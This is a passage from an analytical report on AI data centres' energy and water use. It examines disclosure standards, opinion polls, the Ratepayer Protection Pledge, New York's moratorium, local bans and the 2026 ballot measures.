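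The February report's claim of widespread misinformation has the same problem. It is based partly on a finding that 55 per cent of voters held "negative or uncertain" beliefs about data centres' water use. Uncertainty is not a misconception, and for most data centres it is the only reasonable position, because the operator hasn't published a figure.

The Rainey Center openly sides with the industry. It calls voters' beliefs about water "a messaging opportunity", urges the industry to educate the public, and recommends centring every campaign for data centres on President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay for their own power. It does publish its May questions in full, so outsiders can see these problems. The results are useful for comparing slogans, because respondents' politeness raises support for all of them, but much less useful for forecasting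 opinion.

Other answers in the May poll fit the second account better. Sixty-one per cent wanted Congress to make the pledge binding and only 15 per cent thought a voluntary promise was enough. The question's description of the pledge as having "no legal enforcement mechanism" favoured the first answer, but the 46-point gap is probably too large to come from the wording alone.

Voters also moved away from the industry between February and May. They were asked to choose between making data centres easier to build at home and putting local concerns about electricity and water first, even if more data centres were then built overseas. The lead for putting local concerns first grew from 10 points in February to 20 in May. This shows that voters can respond more warmly to a message in a survey while becoming less willing to accept data centres near home. It doesn't prove that the statement about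 recycling failed, because most Americans never saw it.

### Whom do people believe?

Independent evidence on this question is scarce. TechSpot described a survey of 8,512 US adults, conducted in late January 2026, in which nearly 40 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment and fewer than 10 per cent thought they were mostly good. People who had read or heard a lot about data centres were more negative overall.

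That result weakens the idea that people oppose data centres because they know too little, but doesn't refute it. Much of what people hear can be wrong, and those who live near a controversial project will hear more. Still, the respondents who had heard a lot expected data centres to help with jobs and tax revenue, which people who distrusted the industry completely presumably would not.

Gottfried and colleagues found a distrust of AI companies that covers far more than water and electricity figures. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist with a journalist. Neither had a product to sell, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a company.

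No published experiment appears to test the point on which the two accounts disagree. In a simple test, researchers could show everyone the same figure, such as 0.24 Wh per prompt, and tell randomly assigned groups that it came from Google, from a university, or from Google with an auditor's approval. If the first account is right, all three groups should respond alike. If the second is right, the group told only that the figure came from Google should be the least reassured, and the auditor's approval should remove most of the difference. Asking participants again a month later would show whether any effects last.

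Readers can reasonably discount a company's figures, but not all of them equally. Google's energy figure agrees with independent estimates of around 0.3 Wh, so rejecting it because Google published it would be a mistake. The better reason for caution is that Google chose which prompts and which water use to count.

### Would a common standard settle the argument?

Without a common standard, readers can't easily compare companies' figures for AI water use. The United Nations University's web page *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* lists five drops of water for a Gemini prompt, a fifteenth of a teaspoon for a ChatGPT query and 0.05 litres for a page of text from Mistral. It labels the Gemini figure as cooling water and notes that OpenAI didn't disclose its method, but omits that Mistral's figure covers a full life cycle. A reader would conclude that Mistral's model uses more than 150 times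 as much water as the other two, when much of the difference may come from what each company counted.

Google also wants more consistent measurement. When it published its figures in August 2025, Savannah Goodman, who leads its advanced energy work, told Axios that there was little consensus on how to measure even text generation. The company offered its own method as a step towards agreement. But a standard that Google designs will reflect its choices, such as reporting a median and excluding off-site water.

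The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, or estimate it from the computing used if they don't know it. Developers give this documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, and many open models are exempt. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

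On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they report only how much computation the model needs, because the energy also depends on the chips and the data centre. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it leaves out the energy used for inference, which is the figure people argue about most.

A separate EU rule covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Their operators report electricity, water, waste heat and renewable energy each year to a European database. The rule counts the water a site takes in, not what it consumes, and doesn't distinguish AI from other computing. The Commission publishes combined figures but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so residents can't use the database to look up a nearby data centre.

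The AI Energy Score, a project by Hugging Face, Salesforce and others, gives models one to five stars for the energy their chips use on standard tasks. It helps a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't cover water, and it can't show how much electricity a commercial chatbot uses because its tests don't batch requests.

A 2024 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would have asked the national standards institute to help develop measurement standards and a voluntary reporting system, but Congress didn't pass it. In a November policy paper, OpenAI asks lawmakers to limit developers' use of NDAs. Such limits would make local figures easier to get but wouldn't define what the figures should include.

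| Measure | What it counts | Who sees it | Dispute it could settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act documentation | Training energy; computation for inference | Regulators, on request | How much energy training takes, but only for regulators |
| EU data centre reporting | Site electricity and water intake | Public sees only combined figures | National totals |
| AI Energy Score | Chip energy on standard tasks | Public | Which model is more efficient in the test |
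| California's SB 253 | Company emissions, Scopes 1 and 2 | Public | Whether a company reports at all |
| OpenAI's Ohio reports | Site water and energy | Public, yearly | Local use, if the figures are complete |

None of these would settle the argument over the five drops, because none requires a company to publish both the water used for cooling and the water used at power stations for a query. A standard also can't settle which boundary is right, because someone choosing a chatbot and someone planning a town's water pipes need different figures.

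A disclosure law could require companies to publish more than one figure. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol already does this for electricity, where companies that buy clean power report both location-based and market-based emissions. Under a similar rule, AI companies would report the mean as well as the median, and both on-site and off-site water use. For each data centre, they would report the highest daily water use as well as the annual total. OpenAI could do all of this for its Ohio site without waiting for a law, since the first 800 megawatts aren't due until 2028.

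## Water and electricity in the politics of data centres

People who worry about AI's environmental cost can sign a petition against a data centre, speak at a planning meeting or vote for a ban, and still use a chatbot every day. Many Americans did this in 2026. Hundreds of towns and counties restricted data centres, New York became the first state to pause large new ones, and in November voters sided against data centres in almost every local ballot measure about them. The arguments were mostly about particular data centres rather than the environmental cost of a query, and electricity bills mattered about as much as the environment.

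### Opponents who use AI every day

*Perceptions of AI and data centers* (Buttorff, Danilola and colleagues, 2026) reports an April survey of 1,525 Houston-area residents. Of these, 62.9 per cent opposed a data centre within a mile of their home, 24.5 per cent supported one and the rest were unsure. Among opponents, 29 per cent used AI at least once a day, compared with 37 per cent of supporters. Because there were far more opponents, daily users who opposed a nearby data centre outnumbered those who supported one by two to one.

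The same percentages show that roughly six in ten daily users opposed a nearby data centre, about the same share as among people who had not used AI in the past year. Daily users were somewhat more likely to support one (about 29 per cent, against 20 per cent of non-users), because a larger share of non-users were unsure.

Using AI seems to make more difference to people's views when they are asked about data centres in general. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* describes a national survey by Zencity, which measures public opinion for local governments. The survey found that 48 per cent of daily AI users supported building new data centres, compared with 35 per cent of all respondents. Thirty per cent of all respondents were opposed, whereas Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed construction in their own area. The two samples differ,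 but much of the gap in opposition probably arises because Gallup asked about people's own area.

A town that refuses a data centre avoids the local burden, and its residents keep the service because a distant data centre can answer the same queries. This gives any single town a good reason to refuse, but not every town can do so if AI use keeps growing.

### What the pollsters asked

The Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* reports the January survey that TechSpot described. The 8,512 US adults surveyed judged whether data centres were mostly good, mostly bad or neither for five things.

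| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% |

These are shares of all adults, including the quarter who had heard nothing about data centres. Among those who had heard at least a little, about 52 per cent thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment.

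Among people who had heard a lot about data centres, 67 per cent thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little. The gap was smaller for the environment, with 63 per cent of those who had heard a lot thinking data centres were bad for it, compared with 48 per cent of those who had heard a little. News about data centres may have made people worry about bills, but the group that had heard a lot also contained more men, graduates and people with high incomes, which could also explain some of the difference.

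Democrats and Republicans also disagree less about data centres' effect on energy bills than about their effect on the environment. Half of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans thought data centres were bad for the environment, a gap of 19 points. On home energy costs, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent, a gap of 11 points. A politician who wants votes from both parties therefore has good reason to talk about energy bills.

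Other pollsters combined several complaints in one answer. Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* reports a March 2026 poll in which 1,000 adults chose between two statements. Fifty-three per cent chose the one calling for limits on AI data centres because they use too much power, land and water. A quarter preferred to welcome them for jobs and investment, and 22 per cent were unsure. Someone who wanted limits because of noise or distrust of AI companies had to choose the statement about resources, so the 53 per cent is a reasonable measure of how many people want limits, but not of their reasons.

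In the AP-NORC poll of July 2026, about half of Americans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact. Labow reports that most people in both parties supported making data centres pay for grid upgrades, requiring them to use clean energy and limiting the number of new ones. Most adults were at least somewhat concerned about local electricity prices, water supply and power cuts. Half also thought data centres would be at least somewhat beneficial for jobs and technological progress, so some people who support limits also see benefits.

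Zencity asked what would be important in deciding whether to support a local data centre. Water supply came first, at 86 per cent, followed by electricity costs at 85 per cent, jobs at 65 per cent and tax revenue at 61 per cent. People who rate a factor as important don't necessarily object to a data centre because of it, since a supporter might rate water as important and be satisfied that there is enough.

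### Who pays for the grid

Higher household bills and environmental harm are separate problems, and solving one can make the other worse. If a company builds its own gas-fired power station beside a data centre, other customers may pay nothing extra, but the air gets dirtier. If it buys solar power that needs a new transmission line, emissions may stay low while households help pay for it.

A data centre can also lower bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh of electricity, so that everyone pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh. If the grid has spare capacity and its costs hardly change, the price falls to about 8.3 cents. If the grid needs new equipment costing $400 million a year and all customers share the cost, the price rises to about 11.7 cents. If the data centre pays the $400 million itself, everyone else still pays 10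 cents.

Route Fifty reports on a study that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned from the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics. The study found no evidence that data centres raise household electricity costs, and argued that large ones bring in surplus revenue that offsets other customers' costs. It also found that rates had risen less in Virginia and Texas, where data centre demand has grown most. This is evidence that data centres don't always raise bills, but it gives little indication of what happens once a grid runs out of spare capacity. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy ICF that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 per cent by 2030.

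President Trump has responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise that consumers won't pay for building data centres. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and other technology companies joined after he announced it in March 2026. By 23 July, at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data centre developers, had signed, along with 23 governors, all Republicans. Trump went further than the pledge and promised that bills would fall, saying data centres would generate more power than they needed and sell the rest to the grid.

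Nobody can enforce the pledge. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network in California, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed it were also opposing state efforts "to force them to deliver on their promises". Some lawmakers have tried to make the promise binding. In May, Florida passed a law that its governor said would stop utilities from passing data centres' energy costs on to households and small businesses. A US House committee has approved a bipartisan bill that would make data centres pay for grid upgrades.

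Such laws would be popular. In Houston, fewer than 5 per cent of people in any party group thought households should pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades through higher rates. But even a binding pledge would not settle the arguments about water, noise and emissions.

### The figures used in local disputes

Opponents of a data centre usually compare its demand with the town's. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) quotes a Reddit post about an 800-megawatt data centre planned in Independence, Missouri. According to the post, the data centre would use nearly five times as much power as all the city's homes, businesses and public buildings combined. The first phase would include a 225-megawatt gas-fired power station on the site of an old power plant.

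If the ratio is right and assumes full power, the city uses a little over 160 megawatts on average, which is less than the first gas plant could generate. Data centres rarely run at full power, but at 70 per cent of its maximum the site would still use about three and a half times as much as the city. The post came from an opponent and isn't an engineering study, but its estimate could be wrong by half without weakening the argument much. The argument is therefore much stronger than the claim about a bottle of water per email, which was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

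A dispute in Canada is more about priorities than measurement. Another post quoted by Koyama and colleagues concerns a 400-megawatt data centre planned for Lorneville, New Brunswick. Provincial agencies had encouraged the project, but a vice-president of NB Power, the provincial utility, told councillors in nearby Tantramar that the province was at real risk of running out of electricity and needed a new gas and diesel plant. The post's author asked why the province wanted such a large new customer while warning residents about blackouts.

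Both sides could accept every figure in that dispute and still disagree. Supporters could argue that the data centre might help pay for new power stations that the province needs anyway. Opponents could reply that residents would face the blackouts if the data centre opened before the power stations did. A rule about whose power the utility cuts first might settle this disagreement, but more precise measurements of the data centre's electricity use wouldn't.

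Water disputes depend even more on the individual site. Buttorff and colleagues cite an average of about 300,000 gallons a day for a US data centre, but this can be a poor guide to water use in a particular town. Microsoft expected its site in Wisconsin to average 23,000 gallons a day, while Google's data centres in The Dalles used more than 970,000 a day in 2021.

People also object to water use where they don't see a shortage. In Houston, 64.4 per cent of opponents gave water as a reason, which is about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed. But only 23.6 per cent of respondents thought that getting enough water was a problem where they lived. So at least 17 per cent of respondents must have opposed a data centre partly because of water without seeing a local shortage. They may have been thinking of future droughts or of the rest of Texas, which faces serious water problems. Others may have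 chosen water simply because they associate it with data centres.

Residents need someone they trust to check these figures. Only one in five of Zencity's respondents trusted local officials to give accurate information about a proposed data centre's impact, while 57 per cent trusted independent environmental organisations. Those organisations often campaign against data centres, though, so developers may not accept their figures.

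### New York's pause and the local bans

On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, on large new data centres. She said data centres threatened "to hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty", according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

Although it is called a moratorium, the order pauses only certain state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, local permitting continues, as does the processing of applications the state had already accepted as complete. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year,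 but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until the state finishes a study of the effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

At full power, a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 40,000 typical US homes.

New York acted mostly on expected demand, because the largest data centres had not yet come to the state. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to its grid by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). More than 8 gigawatts of those requests arrived in 2025. The state has to plan for these projects without knowing which ones developers will build.

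State legislators had passed their own moratorium bill, which Hochul's office said needed more work. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that a bill with stringent rules was on its way to the governor and that many upstate New York residents wanted her to sign it.

Maine nearly enacted a moratorium first. Its legislature approved one in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Without the data centre, the site would probably have stayed empty, so the jobs and tax revenue mattered more to the town than they would to a prosperous suburb. A moratorium that exempted such towns might have been better than either the bill or the veto.

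Local governments have moved much faster than states to restrict data centres. Lansing's *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. That total includes regulations as well as bans. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted only moratoriums and bans, in early October. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reported that in August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York.

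So far the bans have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Many towns probably passed bans before anyone had proposed a data centre there, and developers can look for sites elsewhere.

Opposition to specific projects seems to have had a larger effect. Buttorff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research project Data Center Watch that local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. The estimate includes all local opposition, not only formal bans, and counts a project delayed by a few months the same as a cancelled one. The bans may matter more in future if enough towns adopt them to make good sites hard to find.

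### The November 2026 elections

Local ballot measures are the most direct evidence of what voters think about data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that ten states had 41 such measures on 3 November, and that voters sided against data centres in all but one. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states, perhaps because it uses a different definition.

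Ohio had 21 of the ballot measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana, Piqua and others banned data centres entirely. Several of these measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote. A Wisconsin community decided that any development costing more than $450 million will need voters' approval. Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where voters rejected a measure, which would have required extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

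Opponents won 40 of the 41 votes, but they might not do as well elsewhere, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised. Still, opposition in Ohio extends well beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

The effect of data centres on the larger races is harder to judge. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and defeated him. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in data centre construction. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since 1996, after two earlier victories in which electricity bills were a major issue. However, Democrats did well nationally, and Ruddock, who is critical of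 the industry, accepts that statewide races rarely depend on one issue. Voters were also thinking about food prices, corruption and immigration enforcement.

Money from the AI industry made little visible difference. The political fund Leading the Future and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races around the country. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where the ballot measures passed by large margins.

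Most of the candidates who won in the 2026 midterms want to regulate data centres without stopping them. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) examined the stated positions of 393 newly elected members of Congress and found that 62 per cent supported regulation or conditions on development, while 16 per cent supported a ban or moratorium. The 62 per cent would include a member who wants many more data centres but wants them to pay for their own power lines. The parties differed much more on bans, which 23 per cent of the elected Democrats supported, compared with 3 per cent of the Republicans. Twelve of the 34 elected governors supported a pause or ban, and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire was the only Republican among them.

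### The case for building

Supporters' best local argument is that data centres pay property tax, which can fund schools and lower homeowners' taxes, and need few public services. Trump told governors and executives in July that towns with data centres would be "rich" and that if a town refused one, another place would take the money. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, argued that towns should be free to make their own deals. That is a strong objection to a statewide ban when the harms stay within the town, but a weaker one when the data centre draws on a grid or river shared with neighbouring towns.

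How much tax revenue a data centre brings in depends on the terms of its deal. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, and Ruddock cites an estimate by the campaign group Good Jobs First that the exemption's projected cost to the state is approaching $3.3 billion. A town can gain revenue from a project that loses the state money. According to research cited by Koyama and colleagues, data centres also create few permanent jobs compared with other industrial projects of similar size, or at least residents often think so.

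Supporters of data centres point out that building them has been one of the main sources of US economic growth, and that slowing construction could help China catch up in AI. A ban in one state may also move a project to a place with less water or a dirtier grid. Approving a site with strict conditions on cooling and power may be better for the environment than driving the project somewhere with no such conditions.

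Waste heat from some data centres can also be useful. Finnish cities use it to heat homes, and a small data centre warms a public swimming pool in Devon, England. These schemes help where nearby buildings need heat, but would do little for a Texas town in summer.

### Resources, bills or distrust of AI?

At first sight, Koyama and colleagues have the best answer to how much of the opposition is about resources. They collected 798 Reddit posts about data centres, had a language model sort them by their stance, and grouped the posts that were against data centres by theme:

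- resource use and scarcity: 42.8 per cent
- disputed planning decisions and secrecy: 34.2 per cent
- political opposition, such as calls for a national pause: 12.8 per cent
- political and corporate accountability: 8.2 per cent

The largest share is partly a result of the method. The researchers told the model to count any post that expressed concern about water, electricity, costs or health as "against", so someone who worried about water but wanted the data centre anyway could count as an opponent. A stricter definition would count fewer posts about resources as opposition.

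The themes also overlap. "Electricity" was among the top terms in three of the four groups, and the Lorneville post, which is about a power shortage, appears under secrecy and planning. The researchers grouped the model's short explanations of each post, not the posts themselves, so a post's theme could depend on which details the explanation emphasised. A safer conclusion is that most opponents on Reddit mention resources and many of them also complain about how officials or companies behave. One of the most popular stories provoked outrage about both the amount of power and the secrecy. It described a Wyoming data centre that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, "but no one knows who is using it".

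Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and the posts end in January 2026, before most of that year's bans. Two polls asked people about their reasons more directly, but gave them different lists to choose from.

| Concern | Houston opponents | US adults considering a local data centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 79.6% (energy demand) | 58.8% (higher energy or water prices) |
| Environment | 67.8% | 50.4% |
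| Water use | 64.4% | – |
| Property values | 62.3% | – |
| Noise | 45.5% | – |
| Appearance | 40.4% | – |
| Job losses from AI or automation | – | 43.7% |
| AI changing society for the worse | – | 36.5% |

The second column of figures comes from Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 adults. Neither list covers every relevant concern separately. The Houston list had no option for electricity bills, so people worried about bills probably ticked "energy demand" along with those worried about blackouts or emissions. Verasight combined energy and water prices and didn't ask about water shortages.

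Verasight's results show that many people see a data centre as part of AI rather than just another large building. Almost as many would think about job losses as about pollution. A planning vote is one of the few chances ordinary people have to reject anything connected with AI, so some may use it to object to the technology itself and would not be satisfied by a cleaner data centre.

In a limited test of this, the Houston researchers asked opponents how they would feel about a data centre powered mainly by renewable energy instead of fossil fuels. Of these opponents, 32 per cent said they would be more supportive, 53.5 per cent said it would make no difference and 10 per cent said they would be less supportive. Fossil fuel emissions therefore aren't the deciding issue for most opponents. Broader environmental concerns could still matter to many of the 53.5 per cent, because renewable power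 does nothing about water, noise or property values, and it may not lower bills.

A better test would be to ask people which imaginary data centres they would accept, randomly varying each one's water use, effect on bills, noise, tax payments and owner. With enough comparisons, researchers could estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support. They could also compare a data centre that runs AI with an otherwise identical one that stores photographs, to measure how much of the opposition is to AI.

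People are also much more likely to say they would act than to do so. In Verasight's May survey, 40.1 per cent would consider signing a petition against a local data centre and 25.5 per cent would consider speaking against it at a meeting. Fewer than 10 per cent would consider speaking in favour. Even if only one in fifty of those willing to consider speaking against a project did so, a town with 20,000 adults would have about 100 opponents speaking at the meeting. If supporters were equally likely to follow through, about 36 would speak in favour.
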